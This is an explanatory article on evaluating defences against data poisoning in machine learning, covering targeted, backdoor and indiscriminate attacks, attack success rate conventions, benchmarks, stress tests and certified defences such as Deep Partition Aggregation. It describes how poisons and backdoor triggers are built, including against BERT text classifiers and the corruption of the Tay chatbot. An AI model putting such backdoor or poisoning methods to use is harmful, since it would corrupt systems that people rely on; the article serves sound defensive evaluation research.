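# How to evaluate defences against data poisoning: attack success rate, clean accuracy, perturbation budgets and the number of trials

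## What a poisoning experiment measures

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. Adding or altering some of the training examples is enough, because the model learns the fault during ordinary training and the attacker doesn't have to modify it afterwards.

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack, on a system that generated computer worm signatures, to 2006. It also lists cases outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that family. All these systems kept learning from new input after release.

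To test a defence against poisoning, researchers corrupt a training set themselves, train a model with and without the defence, and measure how the models behave. Most use image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as plane, cat and truck.

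### Three kinds of attack

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the trained model to give a chosen wrong label to one particular picture. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) chose a photograph of an otter as the target and altered labrador photographs making up 0.1% of the training images. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered pictures still looked like labradors and kept the label "labrador", so a person checking them would find nothing to correct. This is called a clean-label attack. A network trained on the data misclassified the otter photograph, which nobody had altered. Such attacks barely change accuracy on other pictures, so the model's owner has little reason to suspect anything.

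A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave on any input that carries a chosen mark, the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American street signs that labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow Post-it note was stuck to them. Accuracy on signs without the note dropped by less than one percentage point. Such a model could therefore pass inspection in the scenario they considered, where a customer pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it only if it does well on the customer's own test pictures. A backdoor works on inputs that the attacker has never seen, but unlike a targeted attack, it requires the attacker to place the trigger on the input when the model is in use.

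An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that uses a straight line to separate stop signs from speed-limit signs. The attacker adds training examples that rotate the line, and ordinary stop signs then fall on the wrong side. The crudest method is to mislabel some training examples. Clean-label indiscriminate attacks on deep neural networks must alter a large part of the training set, and in 2022 Cinà and colleagues still considered it an open question whether such attacks could seriously damage these networks under realistic conditions.

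The names vary from paper to paper. NIST calls the indiscriminate kind "availability poisoning". *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) uses "triggerless" for attacks like the one on the otter. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. Gu and colleagues call a backdoor "targeted" when the attacker fixes the wrong label in advance and "untargeted" when any wrong label will do. Readers who see a column headed "targeted" should therefore check whether the test inputs carried a trigger.

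### Where defences act

A defender can filter the data before training. One early filter, by Nelson and colleagues, adds each candidate example to the training set and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. This suits indiscriminate attacks but does little against a targeted poison that leaves overall accuracy unchanged. Deep k-NN, a later filter for clean-label attacks, looks for anomalies by comparing the network's internal representation of each example with those of its nearest neighbours.

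Other defences change the training itself. Early in training, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes, sets aside the examples that the network fits unusually well, since these are the likely poisons. Later it reverses the training step on them, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

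The largest group of defences works on the finished model. Some only inspect it and report whether it contains a backdoor. Others try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the pattern that most reliably sends pictures to the wrong class. They then remove the backdoor by pruning parts of the network or training it further on clean data. According to Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of published backdoor defences act after training and 33% during it, and defences that act only on the data, before training, are rare. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) adds a further stage, in which a screen between the user and the deployed model looks for malicious inputs.

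### One trial, step by step

A trial is one full run of the experiment. The example below is a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 that uses the test conditions of Schwarzschild and colleagues and the poison-making method of Geiping and colleagues.

1. The researcher chooses the target and the base images. A random draw picks a target picture from the test set, a wrong label for it, and the base images, which are clean training pictures that the attacker will alter. The base images usually come from the class whose label the attacker wants the target to receive. The benchmark allows 500 of them among the 50,000 training images.

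2. The researcher makes the poisons. Ideally one would search for the alterations that lead a network, once trained on them, to mislabel the target. Each step of that search would have to account for an entire training run, which is far too expensive for a deep network, so Geiping and colleagues use a shortcut. Training moves a network's parameters along a gradient, the direction that improves its fit to the examples at hand. Write g_t for the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target, and g_p for the summed gradient of the poisons with their own, correct labels. The attacker minimises

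   B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

   which is 0 when the two directions coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. With a small B, a training step that fits the poisons also pushes the network towards mislabelling the target. The search starts from random alterations, adjusts the pixels to lower B on a network already trained on clean data, and after every adjustment cuts back any change that exceeds the permitted size. It runs several times from new starting points, and the attacker keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B.

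3. The researcher trains the victim model with the defence. A new network starts from random parameters and trains on the clean and poisoned images together. The software shuffles the images into random batches and randomly crops and flips them. The attacker may know the network's architecture but none of these random choices. A filter does its work just before this step, and a repair method just after it.

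4. The researcher tests the result by feeding the unaltered target to the model and recording the label. The ordinary test images then show how accurate the model is otherwise.

In a backdoor trial, the researcher first chooses a trigger and a label instead of a target picture. They then add poisoned examples to the training set, either with the trigger visible or with its effect hidden in small pixel changes, and finally place the trigger on test pictures. An indiscriminate trial needs no target, and its last step is only the ordinary test.

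Almost every part of a poisoning experiment involves chance. The target, label and base images are chosen at random, as are the poisons' starting point, the network's initial parameters, and the batches, crops and flips used in training. Some defences also add random noise. The same poisons can therefore succeed in one training run and fail in the next.

What repeated trials measure depends on what varies between them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eight networks from different random starts for each pair of target and wrong label, which shows how much the outcome for that pair depends on randomness in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly assigned targets, so their average combines randomness in training with differences in how easy the images are to attack. They fixed the random assignment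 in advance so that every attack was tested on the same targets. For their larger from-scratch test, on the TinyImageNet dataset, they ran only 25 trials, because each one required training a new network.

### The quantities that papers report

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. What counts as an attempt depends on the attack.

Each targeted trial either succeeds or fails. Xu and colleagues count a success only when the model gives the target the exact label the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve than just any wrong label. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the *Witches' Brew* attack on models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, its ASR was 26%.

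The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor can be measured on a single trained model. Abad and colleagues define it as the number of inputs that activate the backdoor divided by the number of triggered inputs fed to the model. Suppose a researcher adds the trigger to the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that do not already belong to the attacker's class, and the model gives 8,640 of them the attacker's label. The ASR is then 8,640 / 9,000 = 96%. (Papers differ on which pictures belong in the denominator.) Despite the thousands of inputs, this is one trial, because all the results come from a single training run and a single trigger.

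Researchers score an indiscriminate attack by how much it lowers test accuracy, with no separate success rate. They subtract the test accuracy of the model trained on the poisoned set from that of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. For a targeted or backdoor attack, it indicates whether the owner would notice that something is wrong and how much the defence reduces performance in everyday use. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower clean accuracy itself.

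Three further numbers describe how much the attacker was allowed to do. The perturbation radius, ε, caps the change to any single value in a poisoned example. If x is the original picture and x′ the poisoned one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Schwarzschild and colleagues set ε = 8/255 for pixel values from 0 to 1, and Geiping and colleagues write the same radius as ε = 8 for values from 0 to 255. The poison share is the fraction of training examples that the attacker controls, and the poison count is the number of those examples. A paper should give both. Two tests in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues have a poison share of 1%, but one has 25 poisons among 2,500 images and the other has 500 among 50,000.

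The letter ε can have three meanings in discussions of data poisoning. It can be the perturbation radius, the poison share (as Xu and colleagues and Abad and colleagues use it), or the privacy parameter of differential privacy, for which it is the standard symbol. Differential privacy, which NIST lists among the defences against targeted poisoning, is a way of training that limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. Its ε bounds how far adding or removing one record can shift the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. An isolated "ε = 0.03" could therefore mean a radius of about 8 pixel levels, 3% of the training set, or a very strict privacy guarantee. Cinà and colleagues avoid part of this ambiguity by writing p for the poison share.

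### The four cells of a full report

A single ASR measured with the defence on is hard to interpret. A full report gives results for all four combinations of attack on or off and defence on or off. This table shows invented numbers for a backdoor attack on a ten-class image classifier.

| | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Clean accuracy 94.0%, ASR 1% | Clean accuracy 92.5%, ASR 1% |
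| Attack | Clean accuracy 93.8%, ASR 96% | Clean accuracy 91.0%, ASR 12% |

The researcher measures the ASR without an attack by placing the trigger on test pictures and feeding them to a model trained on unpoisoned data. The model still classifies a few pictures as the attacker's class, through ordinary error or because the sticker hides part of the object. This no-attack rate of 1% is the baseline for interpreting the other rates.

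In the column without a defence, the attack raises the ASR from 1% to 96% and barely changes clean accuracy, so the defence has a working attack to stop. If the undefended rate had been 15%, the 12% measured with the defence would be very little evidence that the defence works. Undefended rates can easily be this low in practice. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, and five had success rates below 3% with no defence. A defence tested only on those five attacks in that setting would almost certainly appear to succeed, even if it did nothing.

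In the row with the attack, the defence lowers the ASR from 96% to 12%, which is the result usually emphasised. In the column with the defence, the ASR is 12% with the attack, compared with a floor of 1% without it, so the defence fails to remove 11 percentage points of the attack's effect.

In the row without an attack, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Most training sets are presumably not poisoned, so this is the loss most users would see. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences do not discuss the case without an attack. They recommend that every paper report it, and they included a poison share of zero in their own experiments. When poison is present, the defended model in the table loses another 1.5 points, as might happen if a filter removed clean pictures along with poisoned ones.

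The amount of training needed to fill the four cells depends on the defence. A repair method can start from the network that gave the undefended result, so the two attacked cells share one training run and one set of random choices. A filter or a changed training procedure needs a second run, so part of the difference between the two cells may be due to chance. With such a defence, a targeted attack with 100 trials takes 200 training runs for the attacked cells alone. The cells without an attack need fewer runs, because the researcher can check all 100 targets on the same clean model.

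With an indiscriminate attack, each cell holds only clean accuracy, and the measured effect of the attack depends on the baseline. Suppose accuracy is 94.0% with neither attack nor defence, 92.5% with the defence alone, 70.0% with the attack alone and 88.0% with both. Without the defence, the attack lowers accuracy by 24 points. With the defence, accuracy is 6 points below the original 94.0%, but the defence itself causes 1.5 points of that drop and the attack causes the other 4.5.

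## Three views of what an evaluation should show

Researchers who test defences against poisoning mostly agree on how to compute an attack success rate, but they disagree about what a test should establish. Some want to compare methods fairly, which requires everyone to run the same experiment. Others want to know whether a defence withstands an attacker who is trying to beat it, and they consider a fixed experiment too easy. Still others trust only a mathematical guarantee, because experiments cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet. A defence can look good by one of these standards and poor by another.

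### Comparison under fixed conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because published success rates came from experiments too different to compare. Feature Collision is an attack that alters images until a network represents them internally almost as it represents the target. The paper that introduced it reports 30 trials, mostly with frogs as base images and airplanes as targets, and sets no firm cap on pixel changes. Convex Polytope surrounds the target's internal representation with those of several poisons. Its paper reports 50 trials with ships and frogs, and caps each pixel change at 25.5 levels out of 255. It also compares the attack with Feature Collision, despite the different limits on pixel changes.

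When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original conditions, Feature Collision succeeded in 92% of trials and Convex Polytope in 88%. In the benchmark's transfer test on CIFAR-10, with networks unknown to the attacker, each succeeded in 7%. The main argument for fixed conditions is that if each paper chooses its own targets, limits and networks, a reader cannot tell how much of a success rate comes from the attack and how much from those choices.

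In the main CIFAR-10 benchmark, every attack shares the training recipe as well as the 100 fixed random draws and the 8/255 radius. A backdoor attack may use any patch of 5 × 5 pixels as its trigger. The victim trains in one of two ways:

- In transfer learning, a developer reuses a network trained on other data. Here the network has learned from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The developer freezes all of it except the final layer and trains a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which 25 are poisons. In the white-box version, the victim uses the same frozen network that the attacker used to make the poisons. In the black-box version, the victim uses two other architectures, and the result is the average over both.
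- In training from scratch, the victim starts from random parameters and trains on all 50,000 pictures, including 500 poisons. The result is an average over three architectures.

The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with no defence in place.

| Attack | Type | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | Targeted | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
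| Convex Polytope | Targeted | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Targeted | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | Targeted | not run | not run | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

The success rate of Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of Convex Polytope that places the target at the centre of the poisons, falls from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker does not know the victim's network. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run Witches' Brew on transfer learning because its inventors had not proposed it for that use.

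They concluded that no single ranking of the attacks holds across settings. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded against models trained from scratch in 44% of trials and Witches' Brew in 32%, which reverses their order on CIFAR-10. However, each attack had only 25 trials, so the reversal reflects a difference of three successes, 11 against 8.

The benchmark ranks attacks and contains no defences, but a defender can repeat the same draws with the defence switched on and compare the results with the undefended rates. For backdoors, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, at five poison shares. It reports results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. All the methods run on one codebase, with the same steps for preparing the data, attacking, defending and scoring,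 and a public leaderboard collects the results.

Wu and colleagues argue that a growing list of methods is poor evidence of progress, because researchers usually compare a new method with only a few earlier ones, on a few datasets. Their own comparison leaves out methods with too many settings to tune and methods whose results vary randomly under the same settings. These exclusions make the comparison easier to reproduce, but they may rule out attacks that a determined attacker would use.

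### Stress testing

Defenders using a fixed benchmark know in advance which attacks they will face, but a real attacker can read the paper describing the defence and choose an attack accordingly. Wu and colleagues themselves describe the field as an arms race in which a new defence starts from an observation about existing attacks, and someone soon designs an attack for which the observation is false. For instance, an attacker could try to get past Anti-Backdoor Learning by making poisons that the network learns no faster than ordinary pictures.

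On this view, a low success rate against well-known attacks shows only that the defence handles those attacks. A test should therefore include attacks of different kinds and at least one adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that researchers had hardly explored attacks that adapt to avoid detection.

Abad and colleagues argue for stress testing, using a literature survey and many experiments. The survey covers 183 papers, all but two of them from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. The other two are on popular defences and were published elsewhere. For each paper, they recorded the datasets, architectures, attacks, shares of poisoned data and metrics. They also noted what the defender needs to know or have, and whether the authors considered an adaptive attacker.

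The surveyed papers used a narrow range of datasets and attacks. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most tests used visible triggers and attacks that change the labels of the poisoned pictures, and the five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. By the survey's own count, about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, so its introduction overstates the problem in claiming that researchers almost never test defences against one.

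Abad and colleagues chose 16 defences with working public code, including some that act before, during and after training. They used five attacks, including BadNets and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and the models were three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer architecture that few earlier defence papers had tested. The non-zero poison shares were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Narcissus could not reach the higher shares, because it alters pictures of a single class and one class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100. The more than 3,000 experiments took over 170 days of computing time, excluding two of the defences and the runs that timed out.

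This grid is newer than BackdoorBench and covers harder data. Its designers wanted to include easy cases as well as hard ones because they found that a defence can fail even against attacks that researchers consider too simple to challenge it. However, all five attacks were already in common use, so the experiments test a defence against varied attacks better than against attacks adapted to it.

A stress test is most informative when the attack succeeds, because one working attack refutes a claim of security. If the attack fails, the success rate alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attacker gave up too early.

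### Proof

Supporters of proof want to remove that uncertainty. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences without guarantees often rely on rules of thumb, and that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken such defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has tried, can change the model's answer.

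The best-known example is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced as the first certified defence against general poisoning. In general poisoning, the attacker can add any examples to the training set and remove any from it, up to a fixed total.

1. Split the data. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so inserting a picture cannot move any other picture to a different part.
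2. Train a separate model on each part. Training must give the same model every time it starts from the same data, so the researcher sorts the examples and fixes the random seed.
3. Take a vote. Each of the k models labels the test picture, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class that comes first in the list of classes wins.
4. Compute the certificate, which is the number of training examples that the attacker can insert or delete without changing the winner.

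The certificate follows from the split. One inserted or deleted example changes one part of the data, and therefore at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. Write n_c for the votes of the winning class c, and n_c′ for the votes of another class c′. The certificate is

ρ = ⌊ (n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2 ⌋

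where t_c′ is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 200 models vote on a picture, 140 for "cat" and 60 for "dog". If 39 votes switch from "cat" to "dog", the count is 101 to 99 and "cat" still wins. If 40 switch, the count is 100 to 100. If "cat" comes first in the list, it wins the tie and the certificate is 80/2 = 40 insertions or deletions. If "dog" comes first, the certificate is 79/2 rounded down, which is 39. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because the attacker in effect deletes the original and inserts a new version, which may land in a different part. A certificate of 40 therefore covers 20 altered pictures.

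This argument holds whatever the poisons look like and however much the attacker knows. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the answer may have been wrong from the start. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the certificate is at least as large as the stated budget. Under this measure, the attacker may use a different set of poisons against each test input, with the full budget every time.

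Levine and Feizi summarise their results by the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The table also includes GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Models (k) | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions certified for half the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
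| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More models allow larger certificates, since no certificate can exceed k/2, but each model then trains on fewer examples and makes more mistakes. On MNIST, where the digits are easy to learn, going from 1,200 to 3,000 models raises the certified budget and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 models lowers clean accuracy by almost 26 points, and the vote is then wrong on more than half the pictures even without an attack. The results do not include a baseline network trained on all the data, so these differences between rows understate how much the defence lowers clean accuracy.

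The certified budget depends heavily on what the attacker can do. Levine and Feizi also built a version for an attacker who can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels need to be split among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reaches 89.02% clean accuracy and certifies half the test set against 392 changed labels.

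A theoretical argument suggests that defences against general poisoning have limited room for improvement. The Lethal Dose Conjecture links the number of poisons that any defence can tolerate to the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger gains would then have to come from models that need less data or from stricter limits on the attacker. Most of the certified results from 2025 and 2026 use one of these approaches.

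*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for data by adapting CLIP, a network already trained on pairs of pictures and captions, to a new task with a handful of labelled examples. For each class, the classifier measures how far the test picture is from the examples, discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest, so a few poisoned examples cannot shift the average far. It also compares the picture with the name of the class, which the attacker cannot alter. On the Tiered-ImageNet dataset, certified accuracy was 92% with three poisoned examples, compared with 70% for the previous best method. The guarantee covers poisoning of the labelled examples, but not of the data used to train CLIP.

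Mohgaonkar and colleagues restrict the attacker to changing labels. The original certificate assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many changed labels it would take to flip each model's vote, using a mathematical description of neural networks that is exact only for infinitely wide ones. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covers 219 changed labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000 models of the same type. This is evidence that fewer models can suffice. The 219 is not directly comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392, because it counts only correctly classified pictures, while the 392 covers the whole test set and uses a different type of model. For general poisoning, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition methods as the state of the art.

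Backdoors need a different certificate because DPA's guarantee applies only to one exact test picture. A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to that picture, which could change many votes at once. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover both the poisoned training data and the trigger, as long as each change is small. They train thousands of models on random samples of the data and add random noise to the pictures. Most samples contain few poisoned examples, and the noise masks small alterations. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could certify almost nothing beyond 0.5%.

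Other researchers are extending DPA. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with noise on the test picture to cover backdoors. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies DPA to networks of linked records, where examples are not independent. The argument still works there if no record can affect which part another record belongs to.

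### Where the views conflict

The meaning of an average success rate depends on how the targets are chosen. A benchmark uses random targets, so its average describes a typical picture. Someone concerned with security will object that a real attacker chooses the target and may choose an easy one. Certificates avoid this choice by giving each test picture its own guarantee, but a summary of them can still hide the weak cases. For example, when DPA certifies half of the CIFAR-10 test set against nine changes, the other half has a smaller certificate or the wrong label.

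Budgets are the hardest to reconcile. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow tiny changes to each of 500 pictures, Abad and colleagues alter up to a fifth of the training set, and DPA allows changes of any size to very few pictures. To certify even one test picture against 500 alterations, DPA would have to allow for 1,000 insertions and deletions, which requires at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The models in the table that were trained on 50 pictures each were right only 23.20% of the time. Supporters of benchmarks can fairly say that such a proof leaves out the attacks people actually run, to which supporters of proof can answer that a real attacker has no reason to respect an experiment's limit of 8/255.

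The views also lead to different uses of computing time. A benchmark repeats one setting 100 times. Abad and colleagues use the time to cover many settings. Their defences, attacks, datasets, architectures and non-zero poison shares form 3,840 combinations, so their roughly 3,000 experiments leave little room for repeats. DPA needs no repeated attacks, because the certificate follows exactly from the votes of one set of trained models. Methods that rely on random noise must estimate the votes, and Rose and Oprea accept a 0.1% chance of error in that estimate.

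Opinions on how much accuracy a defence can acceptably lose depend on the protection it gives. With 50 models, DPA mislabels nearly 3,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images even without an attack, while a targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify just one. For most everyday uses, that loss would outweigh the protection. It could be acceptable where a single error chosen by the attacker would do great harm and the clean accuracy is still good enough for the job, as it might be on MNIST. A defence can also block an attack by ruining the model, as Abad and colleagues found with several defences in stress tests on ImageNet-1K.

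The three approaches also differ in who designs the attack. In a benchmark, it is usually the inventor of an earlier attack, who knew nothing about the new defence. In an adaptive test, it is often the defence's own inventors, who know it best but have little to gain from breaking it. A proof needs no attacker, and its results can be combined with those of experiments. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the model's accuracy under the worst attack within the budget, and the accuracy measured under any real attack within the same budget is an upper limit. If DPA certifies 50% of pictures against nine changes, and the best known attack with nine changes brings accuracy down to 65%, then accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between 50% and 65%. This range may not hold for an attacker who can make ten changes.

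## Attack success rate: which attempts count and which targets are chosen

An attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so it depends on which attempts researchers count. In a backdoor test, they choose which inputs carry the trigger and which of those to count, while in a targeted test they choose which pictures to attack. Either choice can change the result by tens of percentage points, even if the attack and the defence stay the same.

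### Which triggered inputs count

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label every triggered picture "cat". A picture of a cat should get that label anyway, so labelling it "cat" is not evidence that the backdoor works. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), which presents an attack on text classifiers, therefore computes the attack success rate only on test sentences whose true label differs from the attacker's target label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same rule for pictures.

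Not every paper states this exclusion. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) divides by all "attacking samples" and does not say whether they include examples already in the target class. In NCI1, one of its two datasets, 2,053 of the 4,110 examples have the target label. If the test set had the same mix and every example counted, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 50%.

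A stricter rule also leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong before the trigger is there. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, use it to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor. Write f for the backdoored model, x for a test input with true label y, T(x) for the same input with the trigger, and y_t for the attacker's label. Their definition is

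ASR = (number of inputs with f(x) = y, y ≠ y_t and f(T(x)) = y_t) / (number of inputs with f(x) = y and y ≠ y_t)

Other attacks only need to work on one class. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measures success by putting the trigger on test pictures from a single class and counting how many get the label the attacker intended.

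The invented defended model from the first section, with 91.0% clean accuracy and an ASR of 12%, shows how much these rules matter. Suppose the attacker's label is "cat" and each of the ten classes has 1,000 test pictures. Without the trigger, the model correctly labels 910 cats and 8,190 of the 9,000 other pictures. With the trigger, it labels 930 cats and 1,080 other pictures as "cat". Those 1,080 include 310 dogs and 270 pictures that the model also misclassified without the trigger.

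| Pictures that count | Successes | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All triggered pictures | 2,010 | 10,000 | 20.1% |
| All except cats | 1,080 | 9,000 | 12.0% |
| All except cats and pictures misclassified without the trigger | 810 | 8,190 | 9.9% |
| Dogs only | 310 | 1,000 | 31.0% |

The rule matters most when the defence works. Counting the cats would add less than half a percentage point to the undefended model's ASR of 96%. If a defence removed the backdoor completely, counting them would still give an ASR of about 10%.

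Under the stricter rule, the denominator depends on which pictures each model classifies correctly, so a defended and an undefended model are scored on different pictures, which makes them harder to compare. A defence that badly damages the model also leaves few pictures to count. Researchers can avoid these problems by using only pictures that both models classify correctly, or by publishing the raw counts.

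Published figures may also not follow the stated formula. In one of the tasks of Corallo and colleagues, a network reads a handwritten digit, and the correct answer is that digit multiplied by a second one, which the attacker cannot change. One attack, FTrojan, failed to plant a backdoor in this task, yet its reported ASR for the answer 0 is 19.0%. About 19% of all digit pairs have the product 0, so a model without a backdoor would score 19% if those pairs counted and close to zero if they did not. Similarly, 4% of digit pairs have the product 24, and the reported ASR for that answer is 3.8%. A breakdown of another attack's results for the answer 0 includes 1,033 inputs whose second digit is 0, which the formula should exclude because their correct answer is already 0. The published rates therefore seem to include inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. Readers can check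 other papers for this by comparing a failed attack's ASR with the target class's share of the test set.

### Successes that need no attack

In the invented example, a model trained on clean data had an ASR of 1%. This no-attack baseline can be much higher when the trigger changes the whole input.

In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested two attacks that use hard-to-notice triggers against text classifiers. One rewrites a sentence in a particular style, such as that of poetry or the Bible, and the other gives it an unusual grammatical structure. For each attack, they trained one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered sentences. The table shows some of the results for BERT, a widely used language model. It includes BadNets, here an attack with a conspicuous trigger, for comparison.

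| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |
| Poetic style | Film reviews (SST-2) | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |
| Grammatical structure | Film reviews (SST-2) | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| BadNets | Film reviews (SST-2) | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |

The style attack's baseline was between 79% and 91% for every style, dataset and model tested. The baseline was this high for two reasons. Some rewritten sentences were so unlike the training data that the model misclassified them. In others, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the attacker's label was now correct.

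Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the backdoored and clean models' rates instead of the ASR alone. This is a clear improvement, but a high baseline limits how large the difference can be. With biblical style as the trigger and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, as the model, the rate on film reviews rose from 80.03% when the model was clean to 97.79% when it was backdoored. The difference is less than 18 points, but only about 20% of the sentences were left for the backdoor to flip. If the clean model's successes all remained successes, the backdoor flipped 89% of the rest. Readers can make this calculation when both rates are published.

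Baselines from one paper do not apply to another. Gupta and colleagues also tested the biblical-style attack on film reviews with BERT, and the ASR of their poisoned model was only 17.0%. They poisoned just 1% of the data and changed no labels, which explains a weak backdoor but not a rate so far below the 80% that Shen and colleagues measured on a clean model. The two groups probably prepared or selected their test sentences differently.

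A high baseline also means that the ASR can stay high after a defence removes the backdoor. On the hate-speech data, a defended model with an ASR of 88% might have no backdoor left.

### Any wrong label, or the attacker's label

"Misclassified" is a weaker condition than "given the attacker's label". The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, because the only wrong label is the attacker's, but they can differ widely when there are ten. Suppose the trigger makes the invented defended model misclassify 1,365 of the 9,100 pictures it had got right, 810 of them as cats and the rest as other things. Counting every error gives an ASR of 15.0%, compared with 9.9% under the strict rule for the label "cat".

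Corallo and colleagues measured both kinds of success on models that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. In their addition task, the network reads a digit and a rule adds a second digit to it. BadNets had an ASR of at most 10.1% when it targeted a particular sum, and 92.6% when any wrong sum counted. The attacks differed, since the poisons in the second trained the model to answer with the next label up, but the task itself accounts for much of the gap. A trigger that makes the network read every picture as a 4 almost always gives a wrong sum, but it gives the sum 9 only when the second digit is 5.

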